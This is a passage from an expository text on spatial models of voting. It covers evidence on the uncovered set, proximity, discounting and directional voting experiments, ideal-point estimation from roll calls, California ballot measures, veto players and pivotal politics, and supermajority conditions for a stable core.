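The second row is the most persuasive, because the uncovered set took up only 18 percent of the Pareto set. If outcomes had been spread evenly over the Pareto set, about five would have fallen inside the uncovered set instead of 17. In the first row every outcome fell inside, but this is weaker evidence because the uncovered set filled 64 percent of the Pareto set. In the large groups, fewer than half of the outcomes were inside. The abstract's claim that outcomes "overwhelmingly lie in or near the uncovered set" is too strong for those groups, even counting near misses.

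Another theory fits the older data equally well. The *strong point* is the policy with the smallest win set, meaning the fewest proposals can defeat it. Grofman and Godfrey report that a preference for policies with small win sets also accounts for about 90 percent of the outcomes. When the yolk is small, the two theories predict almost the same outcomes.

In *Predicting majority rule*, Bower-Bir, Bianco and colleagues (2015) tried to separate the effects of the strong point and the uncovered set. They divided the space into four quadrants around the strong point. If the strong point alone attracted outcomes, each quadrant should contain about a quarter of them. Instead, quadrants with more of the uncovered set had more outcomes. This favours the uncovered set, but as Grofman and Godfrey point out, neither theory explains how members who can propose anything arrive at these policies. The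 clustering also can't show that individuals judge proposals by distance, since outcomes near the centre could come from a preference for fairness or reluctance to keep voting.

Outside the laboratory, researchers also have to estimate the ideal points. The 2017 chapter by Bianco and colleagues describes the US Senate's 1974 debate on education funding and school busing. The original bill was liberal on both issues, and a series of successful amendments moved it into the estimated uncovered set of the whole Senate. The final version lay outside the uncovered set of the Democrats alone, although they held the majority. This is evidence against the view that the majority party simply dictates the outcome.

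### When a majority can change who votes

All these limits assume a fixed set of voters. In *Disenfranchisement in Spatial Voting Games* (November 2026), Lageschulte and Nishimura study what happens when a majority can change the electorate. In their model, each possible electorate leads to a particular policy. Voters apply the same acceptance rule to a proposed electorate, supporting it if its policy is closer to their ideal point than the current electorate's policy.

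If the current electorate adopts a policy in its core, no change to the electorate can win, because no other policy can defeat that one. So when there is a single dimension and the policy is the median, every electorate is safe from such changes. In two dimensions there may be no core, and newcomers can be vulnerable.

Suppose five voters have ideal points at −4, −2, 0, 2 and 4 on a left–right axis, and the policy is always set at the centre of the yolk. Two newcomers arrive who are neutral on this axis but care about a second issue, and both have their ideal point at (0,3). Their arrival moves the policy from (0,0) to about (0,1.07), which is farther from all five original voters. The group would therefore vote five to two to exclude the newcomers.

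If the newcomers' ideal point is (4,3) instead, the policy is about (1.55,0.84). The voters at 2 and 4 now prefer to keep the newcomers, and the vote to exclude them fails four to three. Lageschulte and Nishimura conclude that people who raise a new issue, such as scientists with an urgent warning, may need an ally on the left or right to keep their place in the debate.

The problem would remain under a different way of choosing the policy. Lageschulte and Nishimura prove that in two or more dimensions, for any method that adopts a unanimous electorate's shared ideal point, some electorate would vote to shrink itself. Their example has 27 voters, seven at each corner of an equilateral triangle and one at each of six points inside it or on its edges. Whatever policy the method selects, a majority prefers at least one of those six points to it. That majority would vote to make the person at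 that point the only voter, because the method would then adopt that person's ideal policy. The one-person electorate is stable because its only member has no reason to change it.

Other electorates can cycle, each voting to replace itself with the next. The number of possible electorates is finite, unlike the number of policies on a plane, so there are fewer ways to upset the status quo than in ordinary spatial voting. The theorem shows only that some electorates are unstable under every such method. Which electorates without a core are at risk is an open question.

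## From 1985: Do people judge proposals by distance?

Testing whether people follow the acceptance rule requires individual votes, not just a committee's final choice, and some knowledge of the positions of the voters and options. Most research of this kind concerns elections, where people compare two candidates instead of a proposal and the status quo. The political scientist Bernard Grofman brought the status quo into this research with *The Neglected Role of the Status Quo in Models of Issue Voting* (1985), arguing that voters use current policy to work out what a candidate could achieve.

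### Three ways to judge a promise

Under *proximity* voting, people apply the acceptance rule to two candidates and choose the one whose announced position, p, is closer to their ideal point, x.

Grofman's voters don't expect a candidate to deliver everything. They expect policy to move only part of the way from the status quo, q, towards the promise:

expected policy = q + d(p − q)

Here d is a number between 0 and 1, the share of the promised change that the voter expects to see. (It is not the distance function d(x, p).) Under this rule, called *discounting*, the voter chooses the candidate whose *expected* policy is closest to x. Merrill and Grofman let d differ between candidates, but a single value is enough to show how the rule works.

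The *directional* theory drops distance altogether. Rabinowitz and Macdonald (1989), in *A Directional Theory of Issue Voting*, assume that most people have only a diffuse preference for one direction of policy, which some feel more intensely than others. Each issue has a neutral point, n, and a voter gives each candidate the score

(x − n)(p − n)

When the voter and the candidate are on the same side, the score is positive and grows as the candidate becomes more extreme. Even a lukewarm supporter of a cause therefore prefers a fervent supporter to another lukewarm one. To stop voters from favouring ever more extreme candidates, the theory adds a "region of acceptability", outside which candidates lose support. In an earlier version by Matthews, which Merrill, Grofman and Feld compare with this one, only the side matters.

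Suppose the status quo and the neutral point are both 0, the voter's ideal point is 2, and the candidates are at 3 and 8.

| Rule | Candidate at 3 | Candidate at 8 | Vote |
|---|---|---|---|
| Proximity | 1 away | 6 away | 3 |
| Discounting, d = 0.8 | expected policy 2.4, 0.4 away | expected policy 6.4, 4.4 away | 3 |
| Discounting, d = 0.3 | expected policy 0.9, 1.1 away | expected policy 2.4, 0.4 away | 8 |
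| Directional | score 6 | score 16 | 8 |

The discounter who expects little from politicians votes for the candidate at 8 because that candidate would probably bring policy to about 2.4. This voter switches from the candidate at 3 to the one at 8 when d falls below about 0.36. The directional voter also chooses the candidate at 8, but out of enthusiasm for that candidate's side.

A little algebra shows why the two rules are so hard to tell apart. The squared distance between the voter and the expected policy is

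|x − q|² − 2d(x − q)·(p − q) + d²|p − q|²

The first term is the same for every candidate. Dropping it, dividing by d and changing the sign leaves a score that the discounter wants to be as high as possible:

2(x − q)·(p − q) − d|p − q|²

With d = 1, this ranks candidates by proximity. As d shrinks towards 0, the second term disappears, leaving the directional score with the status quo as the neutral point. Discounting therefore covers the whole range between the proximity and directional rules.

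Moving the status quo away from the neutral point would separate them. If current policy were 4 instead of 0, the voter with d = 0.3 would expect 3.7 from the candidate at 3 and 5.2 from the candidate at 8, and would switch back to the candidate at 3. The directional voter would still choose the candidate at 8, and the proximity voter the one at 3.

### Discounting in a yes-or-no vote

Suppose the same voter, at 2, must accept or reject a single proposal against a status quo of 0. Under the plain acceptance rule, the voter accepts anything between 0 and 4. With d = 0.5, the voter expects a proposal of p to produce a policy of only p/2, and so accepts any proposal between 0 and 8, since p/2 is then between 0 and 4.

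In general, the voter accepts p if

|x − q − d(p − q)| < |x − q|

Dividing by d gives a ball with centre q + (x − q)/d and radius |x − q|/d. This is the ordinary acceptance set enlarged from q by a factor of 1/d, so it is no longer centred on the voter's ideal point. If the neutral point is also the status quo, a directional voter accepts even more proposals, because every proposal on the voter's own side scores above zero.

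Discounting makes people more willing to accept what a rival wants. Suppose the rival's ideal point is 7. Under the plain rule, the voter at 2 refuses it, because 7 is 5 units away and the status quo only 2. A voter at 2 who discounts expects to get 3.5, which is 1.5 units away, and accepts. But if the rival delivers in full, that voter has agreed to something much worse than the status quo.

How much people should discount depends on what they are voting for. A president needs a legislature, and a coalition party has to bargain with its partners. Kedar (2005), in *When Moderate Voters Prefer Extreme Parties*, argues that voters in parliamentary systems often support parties more extreme than themselves to offset these compromises. Lacy reports a similar finding from work with Paolino, that people vote for the candidate most likely to move policy in their direction, given where the legislature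 stands. Voters have much less reason to discount in a referendum on a finished law.

### An experiment on health care

By 2008, more than 50 journal articles had compared these theories using data from over 20 countries, without settling the matter. Tomz and Van Houweling (2008), in *Candidate Positioning and Voter Choice*, explain why. People tend to imagine that a candidate they like for other reasons agrees with them, so these voters look as if they chose by proximity. The theories also usually predict the same vote. On the seven-point scales of the main American election survey, only two of the 196 possible arrangements of a voter and two candidates gave an uncontroversial test of proximity against direction. Few surveys asked where people thought the status quo was.

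Tomz and Van Houweling avoided this by inventing the candidates. In an online survey of American adults between December 2005 and June 2006, they asked people to place themselves on a scale of federal health care policy from −5 to 5. They then showed two candidates, A and B, on the same scale and asked which one the respondent preferred. They waited until the end to ask where current government policy stood, so that the question wouldn't prompt anyone to consider the status quo while choosing.

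They proved that the proximity and directional rules predict different choices only if the voter stands between the neutral point and the midpoint of the two candidates. The proximity and discounting rules predict different choices only if the voter stands between the status quo and that midpoint, and the discounter's d is low enough. Since the survey recorded each person's position first, a computer could place the candidates where the rules were likely to predict different choices. Of the 3,315 people who agreed to take part, 1,564 completed the experiment, and 1,045 of them faced an arrangement of candidates that helped to separate the rules.

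The table shows the three kinds of arrangement for a respondent at 2, with the neutral point at 0 and d = 0.5 for the discounter. The positions are invented, but the last column gives the actual results for everyone who faced that kind of arrangement.

| Status quo | Candidates | Proximity | Discounting | Directional | Share who chose the farther candidate |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| −3 | −1 and 3 | 3 | 3 | 3 | 15.5% of 464 |
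| 3 | 1 and 4 | 1 | 1 | 4 | 25.7% of 261 |
| −3 | 1 and 4 | 1 | 4 | 4 | 44.7% of 320 |

In the first row, no rule gives anyone a reason to choose the farther candidate, so Tomz and Van Houweling treated the 15.5 percent who did as the rate of mistakes, e. If the same rate applies throughout, the other shares follow:

- Directional voters: (0.257 − 0.155) / (1 − 2e), or 14.7 percent.
- Discounters: (0.447 − 0.257) / (1 − 2e), or 27.6 percent.
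- Proximity voters: the remaining 57.7 percent.

Only the directional voters clearly break the acceptance rule. Discounters still choose by distance, but they measure it from the policy they expect rather than the one announced. A researcher who uses announced positions will misjudge their votes because p is measured wrongly. On these figures, about 85 percent of people judge by distance, using either the announced policy or the one they expect.

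Proximity has the largest share and direction the smallest in every version, but the directional share depends heavily on the assumption about how people make mistakes. If people err more often when the choice is close, the directional share falls to between 0.4 and 4.3 percent, and the proximity share rises to between 63 and 71 percent. If some people choose at random, they make up 31 percent of the sample, while 40 percent use proximity, 19 percent use discounting and 10 percent use direction.

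The evidence for discounting has a different weakness. It comes from comparing the second and third rows, where the candidates are the same and the status quo differs. Tomz and Van Houweling controlled where the candidates stood, but respondents decided for themselves where current policy was. Someone who thinks current policy is far over on the wrong side may simply be angrier and want a tougher candidate for that reason.

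Still, the people who appeared to discount were largely those earlier theorists had expected to. An estimated 38.9 percent of independents discounted, compared with 22.0 percent of strong partisans, as did 37.9 percent of ideological moderates, compared with 18.6 percent of people with strong ideologies. Directional voting was estimated at only 2.9 percent among independents but 25.2 percent among strong partisans.

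Tomz and Van Houweling also acknowledge that their data can't show whether each person follows one rule or everyone blends several. If people blend rules, at least 27.6 percent of them give the status quo some weight.

### Tests with words and with real parties

Showing candidates on a number line may encourage people to think about distance. Artiga González and Granic (2019), in *Spatial Voting Meets Spatial Policy Positions*, tested this with 401 Americans who instead read five statements from each of three candidates. The statements were mostly about economic policy, and the mix of left-wing, neutral and right-wing statements determined each candidate's position. Participants rated all three candidates. The experimenters then told each participant that their favourite had dropped out, which left a choice between the other two.

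Between 72 and 76 percent voted for the candidate closer to their own position, similar to the 74.3 percent who did so in the second row of the health care experiment before any correction for mistakes. The number line therefore doesn't seem to have created the preference for nearby candidates. Readers were also good at working out positions from words. On a scale from 0 to 10, they placed the right-wing candidate at 6.89 on average, while the formula based on the statements gave 6.77. But the design can't separate proximity from discounting, so it doesn't replicate the finding that many people take account of the status quo.

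Directional voting has a larger share in real elections. Tiemann (2022), in *Conditions of proximity and directional voting*, used surveys taken after parliamentary elections around the world and kept the 49,009 voters, from 108 elections, whose choice fitted one rule but not the other. Of these, 63.1 percent voted by proximity and 36.9 percent by direction. Directional voting was more common among people with less education and less political knowledge, and where parties were polarised or their positions were unclear.

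Some of that 36.9 percent may be discounters. Tiemann compared only two rules, so a voter who backed an extreme party because they expected coalition partners to moderate it counts as directional. Kedar reinterprets the older dispute between the two theories the same way. The surveys also rely on voters' own placement of the parties, so they have the problem that invented candidates were meant to avoid.

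In Tiemann's full sample, 24.6 percent of voters chose a party that neither rule favoured. Many of them could have voted out of loyalty to a party or admiration for its leader. Their votes are evidence against distance as a complete theory of elections, but weaker evidence about how the same people would judge a proposal with no party or leader attached.

### What a voting record can reveal

Most users of the spatial model assume the distance rule instead of testing it. To estimate ideal points from legislators' votes, they usually add a random element to the value of each option. If dissatisfaction grows with the square of distance, the value of the proposal to a legislator at x is

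−|x − p|² + a random error

and the value of the status quo has the same form, with q in place of p. The legislator votes yes if the proposal's total is higher. On a single dimension, with normally distributed errors, the probability of a yes vote is

Φ( 2(p − q)(x − c) / σ )

where c is the cut point halfway between p and q, σ is the standard deviation of the difference between the two errors, and Φ converts a number into a probability using the normal curve. A legislator exactly at the cut point votes yes half the time. The probability rises towards 1 on the proposal's side and falls towards 0 on the other.

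A computer then searches for the ideal points and cut points that make the whole record of votes most probable. Legislators who nearly always vote together end up close to each other. The units of the scale are arbitrary, so the researcher sets them by convention.

An analyst can infer c from the votes, but not p or q. Suppose that in one case the proposal is 4, the status quo is 10 and σ is 12, and in another the proposal is 6, the status quo is 8 and σ is 4. In both cases, the cut point is 7 and 2(p − q)/σ is −1, so a legislator at 6 votes yes with a probability of 84 percent and a legislator at 8 with a probability of 16 percent. The probabilities also match at every other position, so an analyst could not distinguish a large change with a lot of random error from a small change with little, however many votes there were.

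If a researcher knew σ, the votes would determine both positions on a line, because c gives their average and the steepness of the curve gives the gap between them. On a plane, even knowing σ wouldn't be enough, because sliding p and q together parallel to the dividing line changes neither the line nor the gap, and so leaves every probability the same.

Because of this limit on measurement, a voting record alone can't show whether a legislator accepted a proposal closer to a rival's position than to their own, which the acceptance rule allows. Suppose one legislator is at 3, a rival is at 6, and both vote yes. The record is the same whether the proposal was at 6, the rival's ideal point, or at 4, which is closer to the first legislator.

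Researchers need other information to find the two positions. For instance, if the winner of one vote becomes an option in the next, its position has to fit the dividing lines from both votes. Jeong (2007) used information about the agenda to place proposals and legislators on the same map, and Peress (2013) added records of who had cosponsored each bill.

The record contains some information about how dissatisfaction grows with distance. Carroll, Lewis and colleagues (2012), in *The Structure of Utility in Spatial Models of Voting*, compare the squared-distance curve with a bell-shaped one, which flattens out far from the ideal point. Their example is a legislator who wants no new fighter aircraft. With squared distance, the choice between 1,000 and 998 aircraft matters far more to this legislator than that between 60 and 58, because the squares differ by 3,996 in the first case and 236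 in the second. With a bell curve, 1,000 and 998 seem almost equally bad, so the legislator is almost equally likely to vote for either.

Carroll and colleagues found that the bell curve fitted better through nearly the whole history of the US Congress. Under both curves, a legislator's most likely vote is for the closer option, so the finding doesn't contradict the acceptance rule. But it suggests that the rule is less reliable when both the proposal and the status quo are very far away. The estimated ideal points hardly changed between the two curves. The shape of the curve, however, depends on what the researcher assumes about the random errors.

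### Votes that no ideal point can explain

A researcher can test the distance rule without knowing anyone's ideal point, given enough votes between options whose positions are known. The dividing lines for three votes usually split a plane into seven regions, but three votes, each between two options, can produce eight combinations of choices. One combination therefore fits no ideal point.

Suppose the candidates in three elections on the same day are:

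- for president, (−1,0) against (1,0);
- for the Senate, (0,−1) against (0,1);
- for the House of Representatives, (0,0) against (2,2).

If people vote by straight-line distance, anyone who votes for (−1,0) must have an ideal point with a negative first coordinate, and anyone who votes for (0,−1) must have one with a negative second coordinate. Choosing (2,2) over (0,0) requires the coordinates to add up to more than 2, so nobody who votes this way can make all three choices.

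Henry and Mourifié (2011), in *Euclidean Revealed Preferences*, applied this idea to Americans who voted for all three offices in 2000, 2004 or 2008. They took the candidates' positions from a standard two-dimensional map based on votes in Congress. They also let each voter weight the two dimensions differently and allowed the issues to interact, so that acceptance sets could be ellipses of any shape or tilt. Different weights tilt the dividing lines, so a combination that is impossible for one voter may be possible for another.

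Henry and Mourifié tested whether any spread of weights across the electorate could have produced the observed votes. For a spread to do so, the share of people who voted in one of the ways in any group of combinations can't be larger than the share whose weights would allow it. They found no spread that met this condition within the family they considered, and rejected the model in all three years at the 99 percent level.

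This is strong evidence that distance on that map doesn't fully explain how Americans choose candidates, but weaker evidence against the acceptance rule. The test treats the candidates' positions as known, so errors in the map can look like errors in the theory, and it doesn't allow for voters' occasional mistakes. It also ignores charisma, experience and competence, which a vote on a proposal doesn't involve in the same way. When Henry and Mourifié add a term for such qualities, they estimate that voters care more about the liberal–conservative dimension than about the map's second dimension, which covers social issues.

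### Ballot measures

Ballot measures, like the school-budget referendums, are much closer than elections to the situation the acceptance rule describes. Recent work in California examines how people vote on them.

Boudreau and MacKenzie, in *Ballot Box Representation*, surveyed Californians shortly before the elections of November 2016 and November 2020. They asked about policies that had divided the state's legislators and about propositions on the ballot, then used the answers to estimate each person's ideal point and each proposition's cut point on one liberal–conservative scale. Across ten propositions, the model correctly predicted 81.21 percent of people's choices. For comparison, always guessing the more popular side would get at least half of the choices right.

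In a separate experiment on five propositions, Boudreau and MacKenzie gave some people the parties' official positions, some an account of the likely consequences, and some a map showing their own position and the proposition's. Each kind of information raised the share who chose the closer option by a similar amount. This suggests that some people vote against the rule because they don't know where a proposal stands. People who saw the map may also have inferred that they ought to choose the closer option, but the other two kinds of information gave no such cue.

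The 81 percent shows that a person's place on a left–right scale is a good predictor of how they vote. It doesn't show that the dividing point is halfway between the proposal and the status quo, as the acceptance rule requires. The researchers estimated that point from the votes, so something other than distance could have moved it.

Kendall and Matsusaka (2025), in *The Common Good and Voter Polarization*, study one possibility, a benefit that everyone values regardless of ideology. Their example is a measure that raises property taxes to strengthen flood defences. People differ over the tax, but nobody wants a flood. In their model, the value of a policy p to a voter is

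−(x − p)² + wV(p)

where V(p) is the common benefit and w is the weight that the voter gives it. The voter accepts the proposal if

2(p − q)(x − c) + wG > 0

where G is how much more common benefit the voter expects from p than from q. When w is 0, this is the ordinary acceptance rule.

Suppose the status quo is 0 and the proposal is 4, so the ordinary cut point is 2. If wG is 8 for everyone, the cut point moves to 1. A voter at 1.5 now accepts the proposal, even though the status quo is closer. The votes still divide at a single point, so a researcher who estimated the cut point from them would put it at 1 and see no sign that anyone had departed from the distance rule.

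To detect such departures, Kendall and Matsusaka analysed 96,213 answers from 31,007 people about 168 California propositions between 1986 and 2020. Each person answered only a few questions, so the researchers estimated ideology from party, age, education, income, race and county. They also assumed that people receive different, imperfect information about the common benefit. If people care about that benefit, their votes on a proposition should be more correlated than their ideologies can explain.

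They estimate that 74 percent of voters gave the common good substantial weight. Removing that weight would change the average voter's probability of voting yes as much as moving that voter 63 percent of the way from the median Democrat to the median Republican. Removing it would also change the result of 13 percent of the propositions, mostly from passing to failing. The estimates for particular subjects look sensible, although they rest on few cases. For seven bond measures for water projects, the average probability that a common benefit was at stake was 78.7 percent, compared with 47 percent for all propositions.

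The main difficulty is that a landslide has two possible explanations. The proposal may have offered a large common benefit, or the cut point may have been so far to one side that nearly everyone was closer to the same option. Kendall and Matsusaka assume that extreme cut points are rarer than central ones, because a setter who asks for as much as the median voter will accept puts the cut point near the median. The votes alone can't confirm this assumption.

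They also tested two other explanations for the common-good effect. The effect remained when they used only the 103 economic propositions, which makes a hidden second dimension of conflict a less likely explanation. They also looked separately at people who hadn't heard of a proposition before the survey, and so couldn't have been swayed by its advertising, and found no sign that campaigns had produced the effect.

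If the estimates are right, they count against the acceptance rule itself, at least on an ideological scale, because many people vote for the more distant option when they think it serves everyone. A defender of the rule could add flood safety as another dimension, on which all voters have the same ideal point. The voter at 1.5 would then be choosing the closer option. But someone would have to measure where the proposal and the status quo stand on that dimension, and voters who all want fewer floods may still disagree about whether the proposal would prevent them.

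## From 1995: Vetoes, larger majorities and a status quo that cannot be changed

A committee whose members have ideal points at 1, 3, 4, 8 and 9 will replace a status quo of 7 if three votes are enough. If change takes four votes, 7 survives, because only three members want a lower policy and only two want a higher one. Many political bodies require more than a simple majority or let a president, a second chamber or a coalition partner veto changes, so policies that most members dislike can stay in force.

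### The two pivotal voters

Number n voters from left to right by ideal point, and suppose a proposal needs k votes, where k is more than half of n. On a single dimension with single-peaked preferences, the core follows from counting:

1. A proposal to the right of the status quo, q, can win votes only from people whose ideal points are to the right of q. It needs k of them, so voter n − k + 1 must be to the right of q. This voter is the left pivot.
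2. A proposal to the left of q needs k voters with ideal points to the left of q, so voter k must be there. This voter is the right pivot.
3. If q is at a pivot's ideal point or anywhere between the two, neither condition holds and no proposal can pass.
4. If q is to the right of the right pivot, that pivot and the k − 1 voters numbered below them all prefer the pivot's ideal point to q, so q can lose. The same argument works in mirror image on the left.

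The core is therefore the interval between the two pivots' ideal points, as Miller also shows. Students of legislatures call it the *gridlock interval*.

| Votes needed out of five | Left pivot | Right pivot | Policies that no proposal can defeat |
|---|---|---|---|
| 3 | 4 | 4 | 4 only |
| 4 | 3 | 8 | 3 to 8 |
| 5 | 1 | 9 | 1 to 9 |

The five-member committee ends up at 4 wherever it starts if a proposal needs three votes, but the outcome depends on the starting point if it needs four. With four votes needed and Euclidean preferences, a proposal passes exactly when both pivots, the members at 3 and 8, accept it. From a status quo of 10, the pivot at 8 accepts only proposals between 6 and 10, so policy ends up above 6 and no higher than 8. From a status quo of 0, the pivot at 3 accepts only proposals between 0 and 6, so policy ends up between 3 and 6.

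### Veto players

The political scientist George Tsebelis used this reasoning to compare whole constitutions. *Decision Making in Political Systems* (Tsebelis 1995) defines a *veto player* as an individual or group whose agreement is needed to change policy. The United States has three: the House, the Senate and the president. A single-party government in Britain is the country's only veto player. Coalition governments usually have one for each party.

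If the veto players are individuals, the win set is the area where all their acceptance sets overlap. Adding a veto player either shrinks this area or leaves it unchanged, depending on the new player's position.

Suppose A at (0,0) and B at (6,0) must both agree to any change, and the status quo is (3,4), which is 5 units from each. They both accept anything in the lens where the circles of radius 5 around A and B overlap, including (3,0). The table shows what happens when a third veto player joins them.

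| Third veto player's ideal point | Response to (3,0) | What can still pass |
|---|---|---|
| (2,0) | accept | everything that A and B both accept |
| (3,3) | reject | only the part of the lens within 1 unit of (3,3), such as (3,2.5) |
| (3,9) | reject | nothing |

The player at (2,0) makes no difference because they are directly between A and B. If A and B both prefer a proposal to the status quo, they are both on the proposal's side of the dividing line, and so is everyone between them. Tsebelis (2000), in *Veto Players and Institutional Analysis*, calls such a player "absorbed" and proves that a new veto player changes nothing if their ideal point lies inside the smallest convex shape that contains the others' ideal points. This shape is a line segment for two players and usually a triangle for three.

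The player at (3,9) blocks everything because the status quo now lies inside the triangle of the three ideal points. For any proposal, at least one of these points must be on the status quo's side of the dividing line. Otherwise the whole triangle, including the status quo, would be on the proposal's side. If the status quo were outside the triangle, all three players would accept the point of the triangle nearest to it, because that point would be closer to each of them than the status quo.

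Tsebelis gives an example from France, where the president must sign government ordinances. When the president belongs to the same camp as the parliamentary majority, this requirement is no real obstacle. François Mitterrand, a Socialist president facing a right-wing majority, refused to sign its ordinances. The majority then passed the same measures as ordinary laws, for which the president was not a veto player.

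Veto players who agree to a change may gain very different amounts from it. In the example with only A and B, whoever makes a take-it-or-leave-it offer takes most of the gain. If B proposes, A will accept a policy just short of (5,0), which is about 1 unit from B and almost 5 from A. If A proposes, the policy ends up near (1,0). Tsebelis argues that this gives the US Congress an advantage over the president, because Congress writes the bill that the president must sign or veto. In parliamentary systems, the government usually has this advantage over the legislature.

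Chambers and parties complicate the geometry because their members disagree. A chamber that decides by simple majority can accept a proposal that is farther than the status quo from the centre of its yolk, but the difference must be less than twice the yolk's radius. Small changes may therefore pass even when the status quo is inside the triangle formed by the two chambers' centres and the president. Tsebelis suggests that this helps explain why Bill Clinton's ambitious health care plan failed while smaller changes passed later.

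A chamber may also need a larger majority than its rules seem to require. The European Parliament can pass certain amendments only with the votes of half of *all* its members, plus one. That is about two-thirds of those present if a quarter of the members are absent, and about three-quarters if a third are absent. A party that votes against everything has a similar effect. With six equal parties, a majority requires four, so if one party always refuses, four of the remaining five must agree.

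### Pivotal politics in the United States

Krehbiel, in *Pivotal Politics* (1998), applies the idea of pivotal voters to American lawmaking. Senators can block a bill by refusing to end debate, a tactic called a filibuster, and since 1975 the rule for overcoming it has been a three-fifths vote. The president can veto a bill, and Congress can override the veto with two-thirds of the votes in each chamber. Lecture slides from MIT OpenCourseWare (2020) set out the order of moves in Krehbiel's model:

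1. The median legislator proposes a bill or leaves the status quo alone.
2. The filibuster pivot, whose vote completes a three-fifths majority, decides whether the bill can proceed.
3. The president signs or vetoes it.
4. If the president vetoes it, Congress can override.

Suppose a single chamber has 100 members with ideal points at 1, 2, 3 and so on up to 100. A move to the right needs 60 votes to overcome a filibuster, so the member at 41 must accept it. A move to the left also needs 60 votes, so the member at 60 must accept it. A president at 20 would veto most moves to the right, and overriding the veto takes 67 votes, so the member at 34 must also accept those moves.

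| Obstacles to change | Policies that no proposal can defeat |
|---|---|
| simple majority only | 50 to 51 |
| filibuster, president at 20 | 34 to 60 |
| filibuster, president at 45 | 41 to 60 |
| filibuster, president at 80 | 41 to 67 |

The president at 45 blocks no changes that the filibuster doesn't already block, just as a veto player between two others is absorbed. If an election replaces a president at 20 with one at 80, policies between 34 and 41 can now be changed, while those between 60 and 67 no longer can. The model therefore predicts which old laws a new president can change, as well as whether there will be much legislation.

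Even a policy outside the gridlock interval may not move far. With the president at 20 and a status quo of 30, the member at 34 will support an override only for proposals below 38. So the new policy is far from the middle of the chamber, although more than 60 of the 100 members wanted a bigger change.

In this model, outcomes depend on the positions of the pivots rather than on party labels. Krehbiel concludes that gridlock is normal even when one party controls both Congress and the presidency. This fits the work of David Mayhew, who counted important laws and found no significant difference between periods of unified and divided government. Tsebelis explains Mayhew's result the same way: the minority party nearly always has enough senators to sustain a filibuster, so important bills need support from both parties in either case.

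### How large a majority guarantees stability?

On a single dimension, a core always exists. With more dimensions, a large enough majority requirement can restore it. Greenberg (1979), in *Consistent Majority Rules over Compact Sets of Alternatives*, found exactly how large. Suppose the policy space has m dimensions, is convex and bounded, and includes its own edges. Suppose also that voters have continuous and convex preferences, which include Euclidean ones. A core exists for every possible set of such preferences if and only if

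k > mn / (m + 1)

With 100 voters, this means 67 votes in two dimensions, 76 in three and 91 in nine.

For Euclidean preferences on a plane, a short argument shows why more than two-thirds is enough:

1. For every possible group of k voters, draw the smallest convex shape that contains their ideal points.
2. Each group leaves out fewer than a third of the voters, so any three groups have at least one voter in common. Their three shapes therefore share at least that voter's ideal point.
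3. By Helly's theorem, a standard result in geometry, if every three of these shapes share a point, then all of them share a point.
4. That common point is in the core. If k voters preferred some proposal to it, their whole shape would be on the proposal's side of the dividing line, but the common point belongs to their shape and is on the other side.

In m dimensions, Helly's theorem requires every m + 1 shapes to share a point, which produces Greenberg's fraction.

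The required majority quickly approaches unanimity. Crès and Tvede (2025), in *Existence of majority equilibria with non-ordered preferences*, illustrate this with a group dividing a cake. For any division, all but one of them would prefer to take the remaining person's slice and share it. With ten people, there are nine dimensions, because nine shares determine the tenth. Greenberg's condition then requires more than nine votes out of ten, so everyone must agree.

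But Greenberg's condition has to cover the worst possible arrangement of voters. On a plane, that arrangement puts a third of the voters at each corner of a triangle, where two-thirds will vote to leave any status quo. In Miller's example of 435 voters in two party-like clusters, a core exists when a proposal needs only 230 votes to pass, while Greenberg's condition guarantees one only at 291. A 230-vote requirement is also enough when Miller scatters the ideal points instead. Saari (1997), in *The generic existence of a core for q-rules*, worked out how many dimensions each voting rule allows before a core requires a highly contrived arrangement of voters.

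Caplin and Nalebuff (1991), in *Aggregation and Social Choice*, gave conditions under which a 64 percent majority is enough in any number of dimensions. The policy that survives is the *mean* voter's ideal point, the average of everyone's ideal points. The main assumptions are:

- The electorate is large enough to treat as a continuous distribution.
- For any two policies, a straight line, or its equivalent in more dimensions, separates the people who prefer one from those who prefer the other. Euclidean preferences satisfy this.
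- The logarithm of the density of voters is a concave function. Ideal points spread evenly over a convex shape satisfy this, as do those with a normal distribution, but an electorate divided into separate clusters doesn't.

A triangle shows where such a percentage comes from. If ideal points are spread evenly over it, the mean is its centre of gravity, two-thirds of the way from each corner to the opposite side. A line through the mean parallel to a side cuts off a smaller triangle with (2/3)², or 4/9, of the area, leaving 5/9 of the voters on the other side. No line through the mean leaves more than 5/9 on one side, so no proposal can get more than 55.6 percent against the mean.

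When voters' ideal points are spread evenly over a convex shape in m dimensions, the corresponding maximum is 1 − (m/(m + 1))^m. It rises with the number of dimensions but never exceeds about 63.2 percent.

| Dimensions | Greenberg: any arrangement of voters | Even spread over a convex shape |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | more than 50% | 50% |
| 2 | more than 66.7% | 55.6% |
| 3 | more than 75% | 57.8% |
| 10 | more than 90.9% | 61.4% |

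In *Sixty-Four Percent Majority Rule in Ducal Venice*, Coggins and Perali (1998) point out that the procedure the Venetians designed in 1268 for electing a doge used a supermajority rule that agrees with Caplin and Nalebuff's formula.

Crès and Tvede show that cautious voters can produce stability without any change in the voting rule. Suppose voters accept a proposal only if it is closer to their ideal points than the status quo by some minimum percentage. Under simple majority rule, a minimum of 14 percent guarantees that some policy survives on a plane, and 30 percent guarantees it in any number of dimensions. In the three-voter town with ideal points at (0,0), (6,0) and (0,6), every policy can lose under the plain acceptance rule. If the voters insist on a 14 percent improvement, the policy at about (1.27,1.27) survives, because no two of their smaller acceptance circles overlap.

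### Testing the predictions without seeing the status quo

Testing these models requires knowing where the status quo is, and American budgets offer an unusually clear case. Kiewiet and McCubbins observe in *Presidential Influence on Congressional Appropriations Decisions* that when Congress and the president fail to agree on a budget in time, Congress passes a temporary measure. By long custom, this measure lets an agency spend at last year's rate or the rate in the pending bills, whichever is lower.

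Suppose this fallback is 40, the median member of Congress wants 100, and the member needed for a two-thirds override wants 65. A president who wants 140 can't use the veto to get more than 100, because he prefers 100 to 40. A president who wants 60 would veto 100. But the member at 65 prefers anything between 40 and 90 to the fallback, so Congress can pass almost 90 over a veto, which is about 10 less than it would otherwise pass.

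Kiewiet and McCubbins tested this prediction on 43 federal programs and agencies in the decades after the Second World War. As predicted, presidents' requests had much more influence on agency budgets when presidents wanted to spend less than Congress did. This supports the veto model more directly than a count of laws could, because the fallback came from a known rule. The result also shows why threatening to cut an agency's funding to zero usually fails in Congress, because the members who would have to carry out the threat don't want the agency to close either.

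Most laws have no such fallback. In Tsebelis's example, a bill on workers' health and safety might affect medical care, working conditions, compensation, and leave for pregnant women. Earlier governments may have dealt with each of these in a separate law, so researchers can't identify the status quo until they know what the new bill contains. Voting records don't solve the problem, because they show only the dividing line between two policies.

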